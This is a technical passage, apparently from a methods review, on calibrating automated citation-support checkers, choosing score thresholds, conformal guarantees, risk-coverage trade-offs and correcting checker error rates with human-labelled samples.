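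Counting pieces of evidence doesn't automatically produce good confidence scores. Knafou and colleagues took part in R2C2, a shared test in which systems answer questions about films and give a confidence score and supporting passages with each answer. Their system based its confidence on the number of passages with claims that had passed an entailment check, and the model had no way to rate its own confidence. The system ranked 6th of 25 entries for accuracy, with 92% of its answers correct, but only 13th on the confidence measure, which rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. It rarely gave low confidence when it should have. Knafou and colleagues later found simple rules that would have raised its result on this measure from 0.49 to 0.70, but they based these rules partly on errors in their official entries, so the gain might be smaller on new questions.

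The confidence in R2C2 is about the answer, but the evidence for it comes from checked passages. This assumes that well-supported answers tend to be correct. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) tested this assumption with five models, all now old, on six sets of tasks about long documents. The paper used an automatic checker to sort each model's answers by how well the evidence supported them. It then measured the quality of the best-supported 10%, 20% and so on, and compared the average of these scores with the average when the answers were in random order.

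On Natural Questions, where answers are usually a single fact, sorting by support improved the average by 4 to 20 points. It helped about as much with questions about single obligations in contracts. On QASPER, whose questions about research papers often need several facts, the gain was only 0 to 6 points, and for summaries of government reports it was close to zero.

To find out why, Buchmann and colleagues read the 50 QASPER answers from GPT-3.5 with the lowest support scores. The evidence was insufficient in 46 of them, but the answers were often correct. In those cases, the model had not cited all the evidence its answer depended on. Buchmann and Gurevych later measured the same weakness with CiteControl. A low support score is therefore a good reason to distrust a citation, but for complex questions it is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

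### Recalibration on human labels

If a checker ranks citations well but its numbers are off, a benchmark can correct the numbers. People label a sample of scored citations, and the researchers fit a rule that converts each raw score into a probability that matches the labels. One common rule, Platt scaling, is an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,x+b)}}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

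Here $s$ is the raw score and $p$ is the corrected one. Another method, isotonic regression, requires only that the probability never fall as the raw score rises. Suppose people accept 70% of the citations scored 0.80 but only 60% of an equal number scored 0.85. The method merges the two groups and gives both a probability of 65%.

The correction can greatly change a headline figure. If a benchmark replaced each score in the table of 200 citations with the share supported in its row, the top score would be 0.75. No citation would reach 0.9, and the share that pass would fall from 50% to zero. That result is accurate because the checker hadn't identified any group in which nine out of ten citations hold.

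Platt scaling lowered the calibration error in the chemistry study from 0.093 to 0.060. *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)* (2024) combined the verdicts of up to nine prompts to find factual errors in summaries. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of one combination from 18.7% to 4.3%, even though the researchers had fitted it on other datasets. For another combination, the calibration error fell only from 7.7% to 6.7%.

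Isotonic regression can follow more complicated patterns, but it can overfit its sample. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that this happened when the scores took only a few distinct values, and found Platt scaling the most robust default. The same risk applies to language models that nearly always state 90 or 95. Isotonic regression can also narrow the range of scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models graded diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. Isotonic regression on 330 of the panel's scores raised the models' grades and improved their agreement with the panel, but the range narrowed because the top grade was still 5.

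Recalibration can't supply information that the scores lack. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared models' ratings with those of workers, isotonic regression almost eliminated the average bias. But the best model still explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, and predicting a constant value without using the models gave about as small an average error.

The labels also have to come from the kind of material that the benchmark scores. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* used the same checker, AttrScore, on two sets of scientific claims. Supported claims averaged 0.54 and unsupported ones 0.20 in the first set, compared with 0.83 and 0.50 in the second. The paper attributes the difference among unsupported claims to difficulty, because the wrong passages in the first set were easy to reject, while those in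 the second were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. A score of about 0.5 was typical of a supported claim in the first set and an unsupported claim in the second, so no single conversion rule could be right for both.

The same problem can arise between two systems in one benchmark. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that language models often give longer responses higher scores regardless of quality, and found that correcting for length made its rankings more accurate. A benchmark that fits one rule for all systems should therefore check it on each system separately, which takes more labels. If 75 of 100 labelled citations above the threshold have support, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, but if only 20 are labelled and 15 have support, it is about 19 points.

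## How should the threshold be chosen?

Raising the threshold stops more unsupported citations from passing, but it also fails more sound ones. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much of each error to accept. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) found little research on how to do this for scores from language models. They recommend asking the people responsible for a system which errors they can tolerate before turning to statistics. There are at least five ways to set the threshold, which need different amounts of labelled data and protect against different errors.

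### A fixed default

The simplest method is to pick a round number and keep it. Google Cloud's grounding check uses 0.6 unless a developer changes it, while Bohnet and colleagues and Godbole and Jia used 0.5. A fixed threshold requires no labeled data, and nobody can tune it to favor one system. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used the same thresholds for checking scientific claims across all their datasets and models, partly to avoid fitting them to any one benchmark.

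Using a default threshold assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same thing whichever checker produces it. Sarmah and colleagues tested this indirectly with three open-source libraries that score how faithfully an answer follows its source. All three ran on GPT-4o mini and scored the same 7,703 answers, already labeled as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows the threshold each library needed to pass at least a given share of the faithful answers.

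| Library | 80% pass | 90% pass | 95% pass | 97.5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpTrain | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| RAGAS | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| DeepEval | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.6, UpTrain and RAGAS would pass more than 80% of the faithful answers, but DeepEval would probably pass fewer. To keep 97.5% of the faithful answers, each library would need a threshold of 0, which would also pass every unfaithful answer.

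### The best separation of labelled cases

If people have labelled a sample of citations, researchers can look for the threshold that best separates the supported ones from the rest. "Best" has several definitions, though. Accuracy is the share of citations that end up on the correct side of the threshold. Youden's J gives the two groups equal weight, however many citations each contains:

$$J = \text{share of supported citations that pass} + \text{share of unsupported citations that fail} - 1$$

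In the calibration example from the previous section, a checker scored 200 citations, of which 129 had support. The possible thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Citations that pass | Supported among those | Accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 200 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 71.9% | 70.5% | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 73.6% | 68.5% | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 75.0% | 60.5% | 0.23 |

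Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5, and Youden's J is highest at 0.7. Accuracy peaks at the lower threshold because most of the citations have support, so failing good citations is the more common mistake. On a system with worse citations, the most accurate threshold could be higher, even if the checker behaved the same way.

Sarmah and colleagues also tried choosing the threshold from the shape of the score distribution. If faithful answers cluster near 1 and unfaithful ones near 0, the threshold can be set at the dip between the two peaks. This worked reasonably well for moderate targets, particularly with UpTrain, whose peaks were the most distinct, but it often missed stricter targets. Many DeepEval and RAGAS scores lay around 0.5, with no clear dip.

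None of these measures takes into account that one error may be worse than the other. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, limit the worse error and then minimise the other. They screen AI-written mathematical proofs before experts read them. Valid proofs are rare, and losing one is worse than sending experts an invalid one, so they reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting no more than, say, 5% of the valid ones. A citation benchmark would more likely limit the share of unsupported citations that pass.

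Nie and colleagues also point out that a threshold only selects a point on a checker's existing trade-off. On one set of competition problems, gpt-oss-120b voted repeatedly on each proof, and the proof's score was the share of votes against it. With the 5% limit, this method rejected 38% of the invalid proofs. When the model instead proposed specific errors and then checked each one, it rejected 70%, which no threshold on the original votes could have achieved. Similarly, in the HALLMARK results, the best threshold hardly improved F1 for seven of the eight models.

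### The cost of each error

A threshold can also follow from what the errors cost. Let $b$ be the cost of passing an unsupported citation and $g$ the cost of failing a supported one. If a citation has a probability $p$ of being supported, passing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,b$ and failing it has an expected cost of $p\,g$. Passing is at least as good a choice when

$$(1-p)\,b \le p\,g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{b}{b+g}$$

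If passing a bad citation does four times as much harm as failing a good one, the threshold is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Equal harm gives 0.5, and a ratio of nine to one gives 0.9. Google's default of 0.6 would be right for someone who considers passing a bad citation one and a half times as harmful as failing a good one. A researcher who only wants leads to follow up might mind losing a good source four times as much as seeing a bad one, which gives 0.2.

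The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. In the example with 200 citations, if wrongly passing a citation counts four times as much as wrongly failing one, the total penalty is 194 at a threshold of 0.5, 174 at 0.7 and 154 at 0.9. Failing every citation gives a penalty of only 129, because the rule requires 80% of citations to be supported and even the highest-scoring group reaches only 75%. Someone who applied the rule to the raw scores would pass at least the 100 citations above 0.9 and incur a higher penalty than by passing none.

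In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested the same rule on the related decision of whether to show an answer or say "I don't know". Their model, Qwen3-14B, answered short factual questions without any sources. A correct answer earned $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one lost $\tau$ and an abstention scored zero, so an answer with probability $p$ of being correct scored $p-\tau$ on average. The system showed an answer only if the estimated probability that it was correct was above $\tau$. A version of the model trained to judge answers produced these estimates, and the researchers calibrated them on questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA.

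On new TriviaQA questions, 84% of the answers shown at a threshold of 0.65 were correct, and 89% at 0.85. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the figures were 54% and 66%. Each is below its threshold, so the system would have scored higher by answering nothing. Automatic grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, but the score on NQ-Open was still slightly below zero after a partial human review. The cost rule was the same on both datasets, but the calibration from TriviaQA didn't hold on NQ-Open.

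The harm an error does is also hard to estimate. Sarmah and colleagues suggest presenting the people responsible with hypothetical trade-offs and inferring their tolerance for errors from the answers, but they leave the details to future work. The harm also differs between claims in a single answer. A bad citation for a drug dose matters more than one for an album's release date, but a benchmark with one threshold applies the same standard to both.

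### A precision certified on labels

Most readers who see the share of citations that pass probably want to know what fraction of those citations are actually supported, which is called precision. A benchmark can set a precision target, such as 95%, and use human labels to show that a threshold meets it.

Suppose people check $n$ citations drawn at random from those that pass, and find no errors. If the true precision were 95% or lower, the chance of this would be at most $0.95^n$, which is 5.1% for 58 citations and 4.8% for 59. So if 59 citations contain no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the precision is above 95%. A target of 90% requires 29 citations and one of 99% requires 299. If the sample contains one error, a target of 95% requires 93 citations instead of 59.

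A good threshold can easily fail this test. If 98% of the passing citations are supported, a sample of 59 will contain no errors only about 30% of the time. Labeling mistakes make a clean sample even less likely. If raters wrongly reject one supported citation in twenty, they will accept all 59 only about 5% of the time, even when every passing citation is supported. Because trained raters disagree on roughly one text in ten, a benchmark's test should allow some errors in the sample.

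Testing one threshold after another on the same labels until one passes raises the chance of approving a threshold that misses the target. Each test has up to a 5% chance of this error. With twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one such error could reach 64%. Tests on the same labels are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

The safest solution is to choose the threshold on one set of labels and certify it on another. Another option is to divide the 5% risk of wrongly certifying a threshold among the attempts. With ten candidate thresholds, each gets 0.5%, and a sample with no errors must contain 104 citations instead of 59. Terven and colleagues made a similar correction for five planned comparisons, using a 99% interval for each so that the whole set had about 95% confidence.

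Like recalibration, the certificate covers only the kind of citations in the sample.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration guarantees an error rate without assuming that the scores are calibrated or follow any particular distribution. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* uses it to catch a chosen share of unsupported citations, $1-\alpha$, so that a person can review them. For a share of 90%, α is 0.1. The procedure has four steps:

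1. Collect $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and score them with the checker.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$.
3. Calculate the rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up to a whole number, and set the threshold at the score with that rank, $\tau = s_{(k)}$.
4. Flag every citation that scores τ or less. The others pass.

The proof is short. Suppose a new unsupported citation arrives, and it is the same kind of citation as the $n$ labelled ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined order, so

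$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Ties can't break the guarantee, because the rule also flags a citation whose score equals the threshold.

With 25 citations labelled unsupported and a target of catching 90%, the rank is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, rounded up to 24. The threshold is therefore the second-highest score, and the expected catch rate is at least 24/26, or 92.3%. With 200 citations, the rank is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, rounded up to 181, and the expected rate is at least 90.0%. In repeated tests, the rule caught 92.2% of unsupported citations when the threshold was set from 25 labelled cases and 90.1% when it was set from 200. Using the score below which 90% of the labelled cases fell caught only 84.8% and 89.6%, respectively. A target of 90% requires at least nine labelled unsupported citations, and a target of 95% requires at least 19. With fewer, the rank exceeds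 the number of labelled cases, and the only safe choice is to flag every citation.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of labelled citations, but a benchmark has only one. With 25 citations, there is about a 27% chance that the threshold will catch fewer than 90% of future errors (assuming no tied scores). With 200, the true catch rate will usually be between about 86% and 94%.

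Exchangeability is a much bigger problem. The paper set its thresholds on easily rejected passages from QASA, a set of questions about research papers. It then applied them to 71 harder cases from the SciFact dataset, where the cited evidence contradicted the claim.

| Target catch rate | Threshold | Caught on QASA | Caught on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
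| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

A threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught 37% on SciFact (margin of error 26% to 48%). The formula was correct, but the unsupported citations in SciFact had higher scores than those used to set the threshold. According to the paper, the SciFact cases are close to the hardest that a system would meet in practice, so the rate for real citations is probably between 37% and 90%.

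Resetting the threshold on the harder cases restored the 90% catch rate but raised the threshold to 0.83. At that level, a person would have to review about 46% of the citations from the systems in the study. At the original threshold, the share was about 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2, two research agents. The review workload had looked small partly because the threshold was set for easy errors.

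The paper advises labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in question before relying on a threshold. But a sample of only flagged citations would miss unsupported ones that scored above the old threshold, so the new threshold could again be too low. A random sample of all citations avoids this problem but takes more work. If 10% of citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 2,000 to find 200 unsupported ones.

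### A catch rate is not a precision

A guarantee to catch 90% of unsupported citations does not mean that 90% of the passing citations have support. The precision of what passes also depends on how many citations were unsupported to begin with and how many good ones the threshold keeps:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported} \times \text{kept}}{\text{supported} \times \text{kept} + \text{unsupported} \times (1-\text{caught})}$$

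Suppose 10% of citations are unsupported and the threshold passes 85% of the supported ones. If it rejects 90% of the unsupported ones, then out of 1,000 citations, 765 supported and 10 unsupported ones pass, for a precision of 98.7%. If it rejects only 37% of the unsupported ones, 63 of them pass, and precision falls to 92.4%. Precision would be 90% with no threshold at all, so in the second case the checker would discard 135 supported citations to raise precision by only 2.4 points.

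The fall in precision was small only because most of the citations were supported. If 40% had been unsupported, the same drop in the catch rate would have lowered precision from 92.7% to 66.9%.

The share of hallucinated answers that pass a threshold is easy to confuse with the share of passing answers that are hallucinated. Sarmah and colleagues give the example of an organization that accepts 5% of hallucinated answers and therefore asks for a confidence level of 95%. One of their methods sets the threshold so that 5% of the hallucinated answers pass, which is a catch rate of 95%. Another sets it so that 95% of the faithful answers pass. Neither method ensures that at most 5% of the answers users see are hallucinated.

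A method can also meet a conformal guarantee by leaving answers undecided. Sarmah and colleagues tested a version that gives each answer a set of possible labels (faithful, hallucinated or both) and guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. With UpTrain's scores, the set contained the correct label 98% of the time, but it included both labels for about 63% of the answers.

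### From one threshold to a curve

DeepMind's GopherCite was an early demonstration that a system can give better-supported answers by answering fewer questions. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained the 280-billion-parameter model to back each answer with a word-for-word quote from a page found through Google. A reward model scored several candidate answers and picked the best. If that answer's score was below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know".

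Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. When the system answered every question, 80% of its answers to 115 factual questions met both conditions, as did 67% of its answers to 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. When it declined about 30% of the questions, these shares rose to about 90% and 80%. A threshold on the reward score worked even though the score isn't a probability, because good answers only had to score higher than bad ones. Thresholds on the likelihood of the answer worked less well.

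When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the factual questions, 90% of its answers were good, but the share of all the factual questions that got a good answer fell from 80% to 63%. For the Reddit questions, that share fell from 67% to about 56%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a bad answer is than none. Menick and colleagues also found that the raters' approval was a poor indicator of truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 59% of the answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

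Researchers describe this trade with two numbers for each threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system keeps, and selective risk is the share of errors among those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{N_\tau}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{errors among the } N_\tau \text{ cases kept}}{N_\tau}$$

Coverage is $N_\tau/N$, where $N$ is the number of cases and $N_\tau$ is the number that score $\tau$ or more. Risk is the error rate among those $N_\tau$ cases. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. If every answer has one citation, the share of citations that pass is the coverage. A benchmark that reports only the passing share therefore leaves out the risk, which requires human labels to measure.

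Reporting only the risk is just as misleading. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) used conformal calibration to remove weakly supported claims from a search agent's answers. For each of 30 labelled questions, they noted the highest score of any unsupported claim, then applied the same rank formula to those 30 scores. This extends the guarantee from single claims to whole answers. But with only 30 scores, a 95% target gives a rank of 30, so the threshold depends entirely on the highest score.

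The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna on questions from Google users. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Fully supported among those | Supported answers, out of all questions | Same, if empty answers count as supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 62% | 83% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 43% | 92% |
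| 95% | 17% | 89% | 15% | 98% |

The conformal guarantee applies to the last column, which counts empty answers as passing. At the strictest target, 98% of outputs meet the condition, but only 15% of questions get a supported answer. The passing share avoids this problem if empty answers count as failures. In this study, the same model wrote the answers and labeled them, so the true rate of support could be lower.

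A higher threshold doesn't always reduce the risk. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. For all six, the error rate was higher at 90% and 80% coverage than when the system answered everything. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 51.5% at full coverage to 54.2% at 90% and 56.0% at 80%. The paper concludes that risk falls sharply as a system abstains more, so the improvement must have come at lower coverage. One possible reason for the initial rise in errors is that the confidence score depended only on the clearest of the conditions a claim had to meet, so the score could be high while the other conditions remained in doubt.

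The paper also summarizes each curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. For GPT-4o mini, the area was 0.411, which is lower than its error rate at full coverage and does not show the rise. A single number for the whole curve can hide a problem at the threshold a developer wants to use.

Comparisons between systems can depend on the threshold too. Terven and colleagues compared their trained judge with a simpler filter based on the original model's own estimate. On TriviaQA, at a threshold of 0.65, the judge showed about 41% of answers and the filter about 40%. At 0.85, the judge showed 21%, while the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000. Testing only at 0.65 would have missed this difference, and the filter would have looked useless if tested only at 0.85.

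A citation benchmark should report the share of citations that pass at several thresholds, for example from 0.5 to 0.95, along with the precision measured by human checkers at each. In the example with 200 citations, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the share that pass from 80% to 50% but raises precision only from 72% to 75%. A reader who saw both figures would know that the stricter threshold was hardly worth using. If the benchmark also needs a headline figure, its builders should fix the threshold before they see any system's results and publish the target precision, or the weight given to each kind of error, that they used to choose it.

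## How much does the figure depend on the checker?

The same answers can have a much lower passing share under a strict checker than under a lenient one. Human labels can correct much of this difference, but only if the answers to be labeled are chosen well.

### Five checkers, one set of answers

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice of checker changes the figure. They had four open models, two from Google's Gemma 4 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, answer questions that draw on several research papers. They ran each model with a plain prompt and with the prompts of the research agents OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five checkers then judged whether the cited passages supported the sentences citing them.

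The unsupported rate ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest. These two figures are not quite comparable, because the 3% is for the plain prompt and the agents' rates were a few points higher. But three of the checkers also judged the same 300 cited sentences, and marked 4.3%, 6.7% and 17.7% of them as unsupported.

The researchers had already tested all five checkers on 208 claims from SciFact, where people had labelled whether a passage supported each claim. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that a checker passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it fails.

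| Checker | Sensitivity on SciFact | Specificity on SciFact | Unsupported among the 300 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 0.90 | 0.54 | 4.3% |
| OpenScholar's own check | 0.50 | 0.92 | not compared |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 6.7% |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | not compared |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 | 17.7% |

Strict checkers inflate the unsupported rate because most citations are sound, so wrongly rejecting even a modest share of them can produce more false failures than real ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations, or 5%, lack support. A strict checker that catches 97% of those but wrongly rejects 15% of the other 950 will flag about 191 citations, or 19%. A lenient one that catches half of the bad citations and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones will flag 44, or about 4%.

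Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from false rejections. This is probably right, but nobody labelled the 300 sentences by hand, so the study can't show how much of the rise they account for. The lowest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate either, since AttrScore passed nearly half of the unsupported claims on SciFact.

The checkers also flagged different citations as unsupported. The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 of the 300 sentences and GPT-4o flagged 20, but they had only 5 in common. DeBERTa flagged 53, sharing 9 with AttrScore and 11 with GPT-4o. The paper gives two agreement figures for each pair of checkers. The first, for unsupported citations, is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both checkers. For AttrScore and GPT-4o this is 10/33, or 0.30, and it ranged from 0.27 to 0.30 across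 the three pairs. The second, the same calculation for citations that pass, ranged from 0.90 to 0.96.

The higher figures are weak evidence of agreement, because each checker passed nearly everything. Flagging sentences at random, at the same rates, would still have given 0.87 to 0.94 on what is supported. On what is unsupported, it would have given only 0.05 to 0.10, so the checkers did agree about bad citations more than chance would predict, but far too little for a developer to treat any one checker's list as the list of bad citations. The estimates are also very uncertain because the counts are small. For AttrScore and GPT-4o, the 95% interval for agreement on what is unsupported runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

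Changing the prompt can matter almost as much as changing the checker. On 802 other SciFact claims, AttrScore had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.48 with one prompt, and 0.87 and 0.72 with another. If 90% of a system's citations were supported, the passing share would be 90% with the first prompt and 81% with the second. The first prompt gives the right total only because it would wrongly reject about as many citations as it would wrongly accept.

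### Why a majority vote doesn't settle it

A majority vote among several checkers doesn't establish the true figure, because it averages their different standards without comparing any of them with human judgement. Goo and colleagues make the same objection. A vote of the three checkers would have flagged between 15 and 23 of the 300 sentences, or 5 to 8% (the published figures don't determine the exact number), but there is no reason to expect the true figure to fall in that range. Adding two more checkers as strict as DeBERTa would have raised the result.

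Voting works well when voters make independent mistakes, and language models often don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items from each of three datasets, two on entailment and one on choosing the likelier explanation. Each item already had labels from 100 people. If $k$ voters' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

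$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

On the first dataset, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for nine independent voters with the same individual error rates. On the other two datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

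Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *L-MARS* (2025), a study of a system that answers legal questions, checkers from Google and Anthropic agreed well on whether sources supported 57 claims, with a kappa of 0.68 against a preset minimum of 0.55. But a blinded human check of 65 claims then fell below its own preset minimum. In *LegalCiteTrust*, two rounds with the same checker had a kappa of 0.95, which shows only that the scores are repeatable.

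### Correction with known error rates

If a checker's error rates are known, its reported share can be corrected. Let $\theta$ be the true share of supported citations, $q_1$ the checker's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The checker passes a share $q_1$ of the supported citations and wrongly passes a share $1-q_0$ of the rest, so the share it reports is

$$P = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

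Solving for $\theta$ gives the standard correction, which statisticians have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{P + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for language models that act as judges. One of its examples is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of a system's citations are supported, this judge reports 60%. If 90% are, it reports 84%. The raw share is therefore too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones, which shrinks a true gap of 40 points to 24. The formula recovers the true shares of 50% and 90%.

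The SciFact error rates should in principle correct the shares that the three checkers reported for the 300 sentences:

| Checker | Share passed | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 95.7% | 114% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 226% |
| DeBERTa | 82.3% | 361% |

The error rates from SciFact can't apply to the agents' sentences, because they imply a share above 100%. DeBERTa is the clearest case. On SciFact, it passed 25% of the supported claims and 3% of the unsupported ones. At those rates it would pass at most 25% of any set of citations, but it passed 82% of the agents'. Its sensitivity must have been far higher on the agents' sentences, perhaps because the agents stayed close to the wording of the passages in front of them.

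A checker can be strict on one kind of material and lenient on another. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage, taken from a shared test of search-based systems. The human judges found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. GPT-4o found full support in 46% of the pairs, and the judges found it in 41%. On SciFact, however, GPT-4o had rejected more than half of the claims that people considered supported.

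A checker's error rates can also differ between two systems that answer the same questions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models on multiple-choice questions. The denominator in the correction formula is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A comparison on these questions that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

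A small J also magnifies sampling error, because the formula divides by J. With DeBERTa's J of 0.22 on SciFact, a one-point error in the reported share becomes a 4.5-point error in the corrected share. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each system and treating all estimates with caution when J is low.

### Correction with a labelled sample

A safer method uses labels from the answers that the benchmark is scoring. People label a random sample, and the benchmark adds the average difference between their verdicts and the checker's to the checker's overall share. With $m$ labelled answers, where $y_j$ is the human verdict on answer $j$ and $\hat y_j$ is the checker's (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), the corrected share is

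$$\hat\theta = P + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(y_j - \hat y_j\right)$$

Statisticians call this the difference estimate, and it is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that it is unbiased however poor the checker is, and give its variance. If $d$ is the share of labelled answers on which people and the checker disagree, and the $n$ answers that only the checker scored are separate from the labelled ones, the 95% margin of error is approximately

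$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n} + \frac{d-(\hat\theta-P)^2}{m}}$$

Suppose a checker passes 86% of 5,000 answers, and people label 300 more, chosen at random from the same pool. The people pass 9 answers that the checker fails and fail 3 that it passes. The average difference is (9 − 3)/300, or 2 points, so the corrected share is 88%. The disagreement rate is 12/300, or 4%, which gives a margin of 2.4 points. Using only the 300 labels, of which 88% were passes, would have given a margin of 3.7 points.

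*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for such corrections, expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of labels that would give the same margin without a checker. In this example it is about 680, more than twice the 300 labels used. Scoring an unlimited number of answers automatically would only reduce the margin from 2.4 points to 2.3, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

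The checker in this example agrees with people 96% of the time, but its raw interval would be 86% give or take 1 point, which excludes the corrected estimate of 88%. Many researchers would consider 96% agreement high enough to report the raw share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) specifically warns against this. In simulations with numeric ratings, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was often greatest when people and the judge agreed almost perfectly. The risk was still present for pass-or-fail verdicts.

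A bad checker can make the estimate less precise. If people and the checker had disagreed on 60 of the 300 answers, 33 in one direction and 27 in the other, the corrected share would again be 88%, but with a margin of 5.1 points, which is wider than the margin from the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the checker less weight when it is less informative.

Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) tested the method on citations in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, using two of the systems from the study by Bohnet and colleagues and 300 human labels for each. The difference estimate gave intervals 9% and 15% narrower than the labels alone. When the researchers divided the answers into five bands by the checker's score and corrected each band separately, the intervals became 22% and 29% narrower. This is a reason to keep the support scores even if the headline figure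 needs only passes and failures.

Very small samples are risky. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels, but it is better to use more. If a checker disagrees with people 4% of the time, more than half of all samples of 15 would contain no disagreement and would therefore give a correction of zero.

The difference estimate needs labelled answers that resemble the scored ones, including in the share that are supported. If people label mostly suspicious citations, the average difference no longer applies to the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the formula with sensitivity and specificity still works in that case, as long as the two error rates stay the same. This advantage isn't needed when people can label a random sample of the benchmark's own answers. In the example above, the formula would also give 88%, but with a margin of 2.7 points instead of the difference estimate's 2.4.

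Correction also changes what the figure measures, from the share of answers that pass the checker's threshold to an estimate of the share that people would pass. If a higher threshold cut the checker's share from 86% to 70%, people would pass about 18 points more of the labelled sample than the checker did, and the corrected share would still be close to 88%. The threshold then mainly affects the width of the interval. A benchmark can report both figures, but it should not present the corrected one as the share above a confidence of 0.9.

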